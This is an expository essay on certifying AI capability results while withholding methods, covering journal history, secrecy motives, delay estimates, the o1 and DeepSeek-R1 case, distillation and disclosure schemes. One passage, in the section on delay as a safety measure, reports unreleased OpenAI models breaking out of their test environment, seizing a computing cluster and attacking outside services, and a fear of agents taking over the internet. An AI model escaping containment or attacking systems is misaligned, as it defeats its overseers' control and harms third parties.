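# Publishing AI research results without the methods: verification, secrecy and scientific norms

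## What publication does for science and what would be withheld

Certified publication without methods is a proposal for handling research that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable. A journal or other trusted body would confirm that a laboratory's result is true and publish it, while the laboratory kept its method secret. Supporters hope that researchers could then take credit for a discovery and outsiders could rely on it, without rival laboratories learning how to build stronger systems. The proposal is in tension with ordinary scientific practice, in which people believe a claim largely because others can see how its author reached it.

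The proposal concerns capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable rather than safer or better understood. The laboratory would withhold the method details, meaning whatever another team would need to repeat the result, including the algorithm, data, settings, code and record of failed attempts.

### One discovery, published three ways

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that needs a third of the usual computation to reach the same score on a set of tests, say 1 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations instead of 3 × 10²⁴. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to fit its data. With the same chips, the laboratory can now train three such models instead of one, or a single model larger than it could train before.

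In a full paper the laboratory would describe the algorithm and the data, list the settings, probably attach the code, and plot the saving for models of several sizes. The comparison across sizes matters because a threefold saving on a small model could disappear on a large one. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and that the benefit of several important algorithmic advances depends on the scale of training. Readers could check whether the saving shrank as models grew, repeat the training and, if the method held up, start using it.

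A bare result is a published statement of what a laboratory achieved, without the details of its method. For example, a laboratory might report that it matched a standard model's scores on certain named tests using one third of the computing power. Readers would not learn whether the saving came from a new algorithm or from better-chosen data. They also could not tell whether the laboratory had compared its method with a well-tuned version of the old one, and poor tuning of the old method alone could account for the threefold saving.

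A certified bare result carries the same two sentences and a statement from a trusted body whose reviewers have seen the method details, checked the claim and found it sound. The details stay unpublished. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for safety studies, with four levels of disclosure. At the most open level, researchers publish their code, data and evaluation procedure. At the second, they publish with the sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details redacted. At the third, they share the material only with vetted replicators who agree to keep it confidential. At the lowest, they announce that they are withholding something and explain why, then release it once the risk has fallen. These levels let researchers show their evidence without giving away capabilities. A certified bare result would apply much the same arrangement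 to capability research, where the capability is the whole point of the paper.

### The jobs a paper does

Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, divide scientific communication into four functions. Registration records who found what and when. Certification is the judgement that a claim has passed scrutiny. Awareness is the spread of the claim to people who can use it, and archiving keeps it for later readers. They class registration and certification as services to authors, and awareness and archiving as services to readers. On that division, the proposal would let authors keep most of what they now get from a journal, and readers would bear most of the loss.

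| Function | Full paper | Bare result | Certified bare result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Dates the claim and the method | Dates the claim only | Dates the claim, and the method too if the laboratory lodges a sealed copy |
| Certification | Reviewers first, then any reader with enough computing power | The laboratory's word | Reviewers with access to the method details |
| Awareness | Claim and method reach everyone | Claim reaches everyone | Claim reaches everyone, method reaches the reviewers |
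| Archiving | Complete public record | Claim only | Claim in public, method only where someone keeps a copy |

Registering discoveries was the founding concern of the scientific journal. *Henry Oldenburg & the Invention of Journal Publishing* (Mabe, 2015) reproduces letters between Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society of London, and the chemist Robert Boyle from around the time Oldenburg launched the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665. Oldenburg promised to record who made each new finding, and when, as carefully as the finding itself. He expected that "all Ingenious men" would then be encouraged to share what they knew. In August 1665, Boyle wrote that some experimenters in Oxford feared rival claims if word of their work got out before Oldenburg had registered it.

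The Society, then, offered credit in exchange for disclosure. A laboratory with a certified bare result would get the credit while withholding its methods, which is a worse bargain for readers. Defenders of this arrangement can answer that the realistic alternative is often publishing nothing. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, counts it as a failure of the present system when a discovery goes unpublished for fear of misuse and the researcher loses credit because there was no way to register the insight without publishing it in full. The coalition suggests two remedies. The researcher can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the content and date of a document without revealing it, or deposit a sealed copy with a third party, such as a journal, that can vouch for it later.

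Certification is harder to preserve than priority. Roosendaal and colleagues adopt Karl Popper's view that acceptance by a journal marks a statement as worthy of further criticism, not as certainly true. Outsiders cannot give that criticism without seeing the training method, so the reviewers' opinion is the last informed one for as long as the method stays secret. Roosendaal and colleagues also discuss schemes to move certification from publishers to an independent institution. They object that this would replace negotiation within a self-judging community with an absolute verdict, and the objection is stronger when the community never sees the work. But they also insist that the certifier be independent of the author's own institution, and a laboratory's announcement of its own success does not meet that requirement.

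Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, gives two reasons in *A Modest Proposal* (September 2026) why experimenters have to describe their set-up. Other scientists need the description to check the result by repeating the experiment, and to improve the method or use it to get new results. Both are good in most of science, but supporters of the proposal want to prevent methods from spreading in capability research, so they look for a way to let others check results without being able to reuse the methods.

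### Peer review, preprints and the habits of machine learning

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to specialists in the subject, who look for errors and advise on whether to publish it, usually after changes. The practice is younger than the journal. The Royal Society dates systematic peer review of papers to 1832 and describes its early *Transactions* as an editor-driven periodical. Mabe credits an order of the society's council in March 1665 with introducing peer review, but the later date fits the modern meaning better. Reviewers also negotiate with the author over how large a claim the evidence supports. For the training method, that could mean narrowing "a third of the computing power" to "a third, for models of this size".

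A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post in public before review, or without it. In 2002, Roosendaal and colleagues expected faster digital publishing to increase the pressure on scientists to register findings early, and with it the pressure to publish uncertified work. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, adopted preprints more than most fields. Its researchers began posting papers on arXiv, a free online repository. Partnership on AI counts this change among the community's major successes because it went against strong pressure to publish in closed journals. Posting a paper immediately establishes its date and makes it free to read. Machine learning experiments are also software, so a reader with the code and enough computing power can try a new idea without waiting for a referee.

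AI researchers came to value openness as a principle as well as a convenience. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the community's backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that charged for access, and the move by leading conferences towards open review and demanding code and data.

AI papers published quickly did not always include complete methods. According to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers are struggling to replicate AI studies* (2018), only 6 percent of a sample of 400 papers at top AI conferences included code, and a third included data. But *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, finds a fivefold rise in papers that both shared code and used open datasets. It estimates that the share of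 empirical work others could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent over that period. The researchers inferred these percentages from how well papers documented their work, combined with success rates in earlier replication studies, without rerunning the experiments.

Those figures describe people who submit to conferences, and many companies never do. A Stanford team found that 52.4 percent of 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion had never led a research paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that few laboratories always published runnable systems, and that many left out details needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Partial secrecy is therefore already established in the field, though certification would be new.

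### Three reasons for withholding a method

One reason to withhold a method is to prevent misuse. A threefold saving lets more people afford a capable model, and a few of them may want it for fraud or cyberattacks. Because the danger comes from people with bad intentions, the natural remedy is to keep the method from them while sharing it with those who can build defences. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that computer security researchers work this way, delaying publication of a flaw to give others time to prepare.

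Another reason to withhold methods is to slow rival laboratories so that safety work can keep up. Even well-intentioned, careful rivals would use the saving to train stronger models sooner, leaving researchers less time to test, interpret and control those models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, makes the general case for slower progress. He wants frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, to pace their advances "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He proposes embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating worldwide. Withholding methods would be a different way to pursue the same goal.

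The same reasoning supports publishing safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei counts on other companies adopting safety techniques once their inventors publish them. Competitors can easily copy a published technique, which is an argument for publishing safety methods but withholding capability methods, at least where anyone can tell the two apart.

The third and most familiar reason is profit. A laboratory that alone knows how to train at a third of the cost can undercut its competitors or outbuild them. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, a preprint from October 2026, describes a detector that tries to spot new research topics early. A company, Loxyn SAS, holds the detector's specification, and the preprint states plainly that the choice not to publish it is commercial. The researchers concede that no reader can rebuild the detector. Instead,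 they seal its predictions before the outcome is known and offer a public rule for judging them.

Most cases are harder to interpret. For the training method, all three reasons support announcing the saving and withholding the details. Partnership on AI warns that a company could adopt an overly restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established institutions to govern such decisions, partly so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Amodei's call for a slowdown met similar suspicion. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that some critics took it for marketing, and that David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, saw the pleas for government intervention as a request to shield the leading firms from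 competition. Sacks also said that laboratories that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval.

A laboratory may hold all three motives at once, but each would lead it to act differently over time. A laboratory that fears only misuse has no reason to hide the method from a careful competitor. One that is concerned about pace has a strong reason to hide it, and should also be cautious about using the method in its own next model. A laboratory that wants profit will show the method to anyone who pays enough, and will guard a safety technique just as closely if it is lucrative. On the day of the announcement, outsiders see only that the method is missing. They learn how the laboratory acts months or years later, if at all.

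### Origins of the debate

Misuse dominated the early discussion. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues described how criminals, states and others might use AI for attacks, drawing on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. They urged the field to explore new models of openness, starting with pre-publication review, an assessment of whether publishing the research would do harm. They also suggested licensing access through a central point, and sharing arrangements that favour safety and security. They deliberately left out any "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups without hostile aims, though they called such threats real, important and urgent. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the 26 authors.

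A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text, but initially withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November. Some researchers welcomed the decision, or at least the conversation it began. Others were scathing. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The dispute was chiefly about access to a trained model. A training method is in one respect more sensitive, because whoever has it can apply it to later models.

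Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to calm the debate by asking what the two camps disagreed about. Both positions appeared in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, which called for restricting dissemination where misuse was likely and endangered public health or safety, but also for keeping AI research open to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of the disagreement to differing beliefs about facts. People disagree about how dangerous misuse is compared with the concentration of power that secrecy brings, and about whether withholding works when another group may soon make and release the same thing. They also disagree about how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive, which determines whether it is worth building careful publication habits early.

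Partnership on AI followed in 2021 with six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its supporting guidance contains an early sketch of certification without immediate disclosure. Authors tell reviewers that they may want a delay. If the paper passes review, they ask the journal to hold it until a set date, and they list it in a log of accepted but unpublished work that they can show to employers. Unlike with a certified bare result, the method is eventually published. Rivalry appears in the guidance mostly as a complication, for instance when a company delays a release to work on safeguards and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them.

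By 2026, the central concern had become that publication would speed up other laboratories. That concern now extends to informal talk. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) disputes the assumption that safety-minded people can discuss capabilities freely because the experts have already thought of everything. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treats capability progress itself as the danger and includes pre-publication review in a list of 28 ways to verify an international halt to frontier research. Scher starts from the premise that progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so a limit on chips alone would leave the other two free to advance. A method that does the same work with a third of the computing power would undo a two-thirds cut in chips for any laboratory that learned it.

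## How a published method speeds up other labs

A rival laboratory that read a full paper on the one-third training method would learn that such a saving is possible, roughly where to look for it, and exactly how to get it. If the paper gave only the result, the rival would still learn that the saving is possible, but it would have less guidance on where to look and would have to work out the method itself. How long secrecy delays the rival depends on how much of that work it can skip because it knows the saving is possible.

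### What a rival learns

Most research ideas fail, so a laboratory that knows an idea has worked elsewhere can spend money on it with much less risk. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, compares this to the four-minute mile: after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put a lot of effort into it. *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites an unnamed source who said that the Chinese company DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. The launch convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet, even though OpenAI had not told him how to build one.

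A rival that knows the general approach can get close to a result without the full method. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design of DeepMind's network but not its exact architecture, its training tricks or the measure of error it was trained to minimise. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure and AlphaFold 2 about 90. The missing details may explain most of that difference, though the academic team also seems to have used about half the computing power.

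A published method saves rival labs trial and error by giving them the settings, the order of training and, if the paper reports them, the promising variations that failed. Working these out by experiment is expensive. Epoch AI finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so anything they learn from other labs has not removed their need to experiment.

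Bare results differ in how much they help rivals decide where to look. The one-third announcement alone leaves rivals guessing whether the saving came from the algorithm or the data. If the laboratory adds that it came from the order in which the model saw its training data, rivals have much less left to search. Certification can also help rivals. A rival may doubt a competitor's unsupported claim and wait for more evidence before committing researchers to it, but it has less reason to wait once independent reviewers confirm that they have seen the method and that it works. A certified bare result would therefore probably delay rivals somewhat less than an uncertified one with the same wording.

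### How much delay secrecy buys

In a hypothetical case, a rival lab would need 12 months to find a training method alone, 6 months if it knew only the result, and 2 months if it had the full paper. Compared with full publication, complete silence would delay the rival by 10 months. Publishing the result without the method would delay it by only 4 months, because knowing the result saves the rival 6 months.

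The answer changes a great deal with the numbers, all of them again invented:

| Situation | Alone (A) | Bare result (B) | Full paper (P) | Silence buys | Withholding the recipe buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12 months | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Method is easy to guess once known to exist | 12 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Announcement gives little direction | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Rival has nearly found the method already | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
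| Method is hard to use even with the paper | 12 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

Withholding the recipe delays rivals very little when B, the time they need without it, is close to P, the time they need with it. That happens when experts can work out the method just from knowing that it succeeded, and also when the written recipe leaves out so much practical skill that readers still have to work most of it out themselves. The final training run doesn't affect the difference between B and P, because a rival has to do it whether or not it has read the paper. Epoch AI suggests three months as a plausible length for such a run.

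Leaks shorten the delay further. If an employee passes on the method one month after the announcement, and the rival needs two more months to get it working, the rival has it working in month 3. Secrecy then delays the rival by one month instead of four. If the chance of such a leak is 50%, the expected delay is two and a half months.

The presence of several rivals matters even more. Suppose that, knowing only the result, the fastest rival would find the method in 3 months and the slowest in 12. If the fastest then publishes it, the slowest has it two months later, in month 5. The slowest would have had it in month 2 if the original laboratory had published at the start, so secrecy delayed that rival by 3 months. A calculation that ignored the other rivals would have given a delay of 10 months.

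The delays caused by withholding methods do not add up from one method to the next. Suppose a leading laboratory finds a new method every month, and a rival gets each one after six months instead of two. The rival's methods are then four months further behind, and the gap is the same a year later. The gap would grow only if the missing methods slowed the rival's own research, which could happen where laboratories use their best models to help build the next ones.

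### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and published little more than the result. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier model, had solved 12 percent. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Two charts showed that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think.

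Competitors thus learned that the approach worked, which direction to pursue, and that putting more resources into it would probably improve results. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the rules for giving rewards. It also showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw text, citing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor the model's thinking. OpenAI therefore withheld information at least partly for commercial reasons, though its motive does not change the effect on a rival's timetable.

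DeepSeek published a training method about four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model, and first trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. They used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The scores came from simple rule-based checks, such as whether the final answer was correct or the program ran. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

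*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the four stages in which DeepSeek built R1. The researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Next they had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 samples that included both these answers and ordinary writing. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness, with another model scoring the answers. A competitor who had read only OpenAI's announcement would have had to discover that simple rules were enough to set the rewards and that this order of stages worked.

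The finished model, R1, was about as good as o1. According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had reported 74.4 and 77.3 percent for o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

In the calculation, B was at most about four months for DeepSeek, including the time to train the model and write the paper. Other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had one working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. B for reasoning models was therefore well below the six months in the invented example, at least for capable laboratories.

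The case is much less informative about A, the time DeepSeek would have needed if OpenAI had kept quiet. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think-tank CSIS, describes how High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, spent roughly $180 million on two data centres when only four other companies in China had as many chips. Gregory Allen, who wrote the report, concluded that American laboratories had independently found some of DeepSeek's innovations and that others were "genuinely new", according to Fortune (2025). Given these dates, DeepSeek might have produced R1 by January 2025 without any news from OpenAI, or the news might have saved it a year. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its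 real lead longer than four months.

DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI's models as well as from its announcement. Anyone with an account can query a model and train another on the answers. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, which made o1 harder to copy this way, but its answers and summaries were visible. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of the words that different models overuse, which might suggest that DeepSeek had trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's, but it is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. If outputs did help, DeepSeek gained some of its speed in a way that withholding a method doesn't prevent.

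Four months after OpenAI announced o1 without disclosing how it was trained, DeepSeek published a method that worked about as well. Labs that could never have reconstructed OpenAI's method could use DeepSeek's instead.

### What one method is worth

A laboratory that learns a method a month late does not take a month longer to build a more capable model. Researchers compare the two delays using effective computing power, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. A method that gets the same result with one-third of the computing power triples a laboratory's effective computing power.

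Estimates of how fast such gains normally arrive vary widely. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the field's progress at the equivalent of doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a threefold saving equals 8 to 22 months of normal progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from December 2025, instead estimated how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. It put the decline at a factor of 16 to 60 a year, which makes a threefold saving equivalent to only three to five months of progress. One commenter on the analysis thought this estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that threefold a year would be too low.

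The faster rate is more relevant to a laboratory that is catching up, because it includes what followers gain by copying. If followers can expect a threefold saving every few months from all sources together, withholding one method will hardly affect them. The leading laboratories would have to act together and withhold most of their methods to make much difference.

Methods also matter less at the frontier than further behind it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression, a statistical technique for separating several influences on one outcome, to divide differences in score among computing power, progress shared by the whole field, techniques particular to one company, and features of individual models.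 Between the first and last parts of the period, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. But the computing power behind the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

For smaller models, by contrast, the computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell about 50-fold, with company techniques and shared progress contributing equally. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Some of the efficiency that seems to come from a company's secret techniques may therefore depend on how a particular model turned out.

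The data behind these results end soon after R1 appeared, so they mostly predate the spread of reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers a much larger gain in efficiency than most. The regression also assumes that an improvement in method multiplies efficiency by the same amount at every scale. Epoch AI thinks this is untrue of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

Still, withholding an efficient method helps people who fear misuse more than people who want to slow the race. It does most to keep a given level of ability from people with few chips. It does less to slow a rich competitor at the frontier, which can buy more chips.

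### China with and without fast-following

The best-known attempt to measure how much trailing laboratories gain from leading ones comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In December 2026, it estimated that Chinese laboratories were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones. It estimated that they would be about 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following, which means catching up by using what a leader has already found or shown to be possible.

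The smaller figure comes largely from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of ability and dates each model by its public release. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk suspects the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies often hold back their best models for months before release.

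The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank. IFP estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, and that by past trends this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its evidence included DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on R1's answers.

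Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is like gaining two doublings, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. At the same rate, a threefold saving that only one side had would be worth about five months.

Several published estimates agree with these numbers, but not all are independent. 80,000 Hours relies on IFP. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months and quotes Saif Khan's estimate that it could almost double without distillation, but Khan has also written on the subject for IFP. An IFP report from August 2026 assumed a tenfold advantage in computing power rather than a sixteenfold one. It gave the current lead as about 8 months and cited an American industry estimate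 that stopping distillation would add about 7 more. Across these sources, the estimated gap without distillation ranges from about 6 to 15 months.

### Papers, outputs, people and theft

Almost all the catch-up in ChinaTalk's figures comes from distillation, or training on another model's outputs. The two estimates differ by about seven months, and distillation accounts for 6.5 of them. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit is somewhat larger and lists other channels: blog posts about promising techniques, gossip at parties, stolen secrets, and training data that become much cheaper a few months after the leaders buy them. But it has no comparable measurement for these, and the remaining half month is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

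IFP's figure of 13 months is based on the historical relation between computing power and ability, from a period when laboratories read one another's papers. It therefore probably describes a world in which Chinese laboratories stop copying American models but keep reading American research. These estimates do not cover how far behind they would be without the research, so they are not evidence that papers hardly matter.

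Companies can at least see when their models are being distilled. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of material collected by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that some of the most useful material is hard to hide. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the files Claude edits and the tests it runs are visible on the developer's own machine.

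Developers disagree about how much this copying achieves. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, with large gains where a laboratory lacks its own training process for some skill. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied outputs mostly help to get a model started and that the major gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation could not fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to innovations in the laboratories' own papers. If these sceptics are right, methods, including recipes like R1's, matter more than ChinaTalk's figures suggest.

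Staff moves and theft are harder to count. Epoch AI notes that researchers carry knowledge in both directions between rich and poorer laboratories, and that large laboratories still read the academic literature. If the leading laboratories persuaded everyone to withhold methods, they would therefore lose access to other laboratories' methods too. IFP believes that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief with the weights could run the model at once, but would still need the training method to build a better one.

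A laboratory can withhold every detail of the one-third method and still give away a good part of the benefit by selling access to the model it trained. ChinaTalk draws a related conclusion about policy. If fast-following is worth about six months, and American companies hold each new model back six months longer, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between American and Chinese companies may hardly change.

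### Delay as a safety measure

The argument for slowing down depends on having something useful to do with the time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. By September 2026, he believed current models could teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

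Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment, taken over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

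Withholding methods would give safety researchers more time and also protect the leader's margin. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should keep the lead as large as possible.

Both benefits depend on what the leader does next. A laboratory that withholds the one-third method but trains with it at full speed holds back its rivals and still pushes the frontier forward. The leader may also never use its lead to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The lead in the invented example is also shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, at four months for methods that rivals cannot easily guess.

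IFP's August report was more cautious in assessing the danger. It found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but how far this would speed up progress was much less certain. It recommended that companies share more information about that automation while protecting their models from copying and theft, which is close to publishing results without methods.

### The case for sharing what models can do

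*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) argues that people prepare better when they know what AI can do. It was written for colleagues at ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. Developers who underestimate their own systems will guard them too lightly, and governments tend to act on abilities they have seen. The people developing AI already have a good sense of what it can do, so published information mostly helps outsiders. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

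Christiano also worried about sudden jumps. In 2023, companies were spending billions on larger language models and far less on turning them into agents that could carry out tasks. If companies kept neglecting agents, a small investment later could produce a large, abrupt gain. Christiano guessed that speeding up work on agents by one day would slow later progress by half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. An extra day at that later stage, with powerful systems available to study, would be worth about two days in 2023, so the half day gained would roughly make up for the day lost.

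Christiano's calculation supports progress in 2023 because the valuable time was still ahead, and Amodei agrees that a slowdown then would have achieved little. But if Amodei is right that the critical period has begun, a day lost in 2026 is already one of the valuable ones, and getting half of it back later would not make up for the loss.

Christiano was also defending something narrower than full publication: the release of test results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and details of agent design that were hard to separate from them. This argument supports announcing that a model now trains with a third of the computing power, but it is a much weaker reason to publish the training method. Christiano also considered the worry about sudden jumps less important for efficiency gains than for agents.

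Even so, withholding methods could also cause sudden jumps. Suppose a group of laboratories keeps ten methods secret, each of which increases effective computing power by 20 percent. If all ten leak together, or are released from deposit on the same day, the effective computing power of a rival that had none of them immediately rises about sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). If the laboratories had published the methods one at a time, the rival would have become stronger sooner, but in smaller steps that others could anticipate.

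## How a journal could certify a result without printing the method

To certify the one-third training method, a journal would have to examine the details it had agreed not to print. Nobody appears to have published a direct proposal for journals to certify capability research this way, and no journal appears to have adopted one. Two schemes from 2026 come close, but both concern AI safety research. They settle many practical questions, such as who may read the confidential material, but would need changes to cover secret methods for building stronger models.

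### The closest written schemes

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rules cover claims that a model is safe enough to release, which companies often publish without showing the evidence. Authors would list each such claim, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three tiers. In the public tier, anyone can get the materials and repeat the evaluation. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel examines the materials and readers get a summary. In the restricted tier, for materials that authors cannot show even to a panel, they may mention the claim as background but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

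A certified bare result resembles a claim in the controlled tier, which in this scheme carries "strong but qualified" support. But the rules would not cover the one-third method, because they apply to judgements such as "safe enough" and leave out test scores unless the authors use them to justify a release. A claim about computing power and scores on named tests is still much easier to check than a claim about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

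*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes the other scheme, which has four levels of disclosure and separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. The scheme is modeled on the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep their manufacturing methods secret.

| Level | What the researchers release | Applied to the one-third method |
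|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation procedure and overall results | A full paper |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details, and with the reason on record | Scores, computing totals and test code, without the algorithm or training data |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | Reviewers read the training code and perhaps run it |
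| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, the material itself once risks fall or defences exist | A deposit with an opening date |

A certified bare result would combine L1, L2 and L3. The comparison with drugs is limited, because a doctor can test a pill without knowing how the factory made it. The claim about the one-third method is about how the laboratory made the model, so somebody outside the laboratory has to look at the process.

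*Epistemic Norms* aims to make claims auditable but does not try to certify that any system is safe, because nobody can test a general-purpose AI system in every situation it might meet. This objection is weaker against a certificate that covers only named tests and model sizes.

### Submission and the choice of reviewers

The laboratory would first submit the details of its method, including failed attempts and the records of every training run. It would also have to submit the version of the old method it used for comparison, so that reviewers could check how that version was tuned. A laboratory might leave out the runs in which the saving disappeared, and reviewers could easily miss the omission. *Epistemic Norms* asks authors to publish a digital fingerprint of each important file so that others can detect later changes. Fingerprints would stop the laboratory from swapping files after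 the review, but would not reveal a file it never sent.

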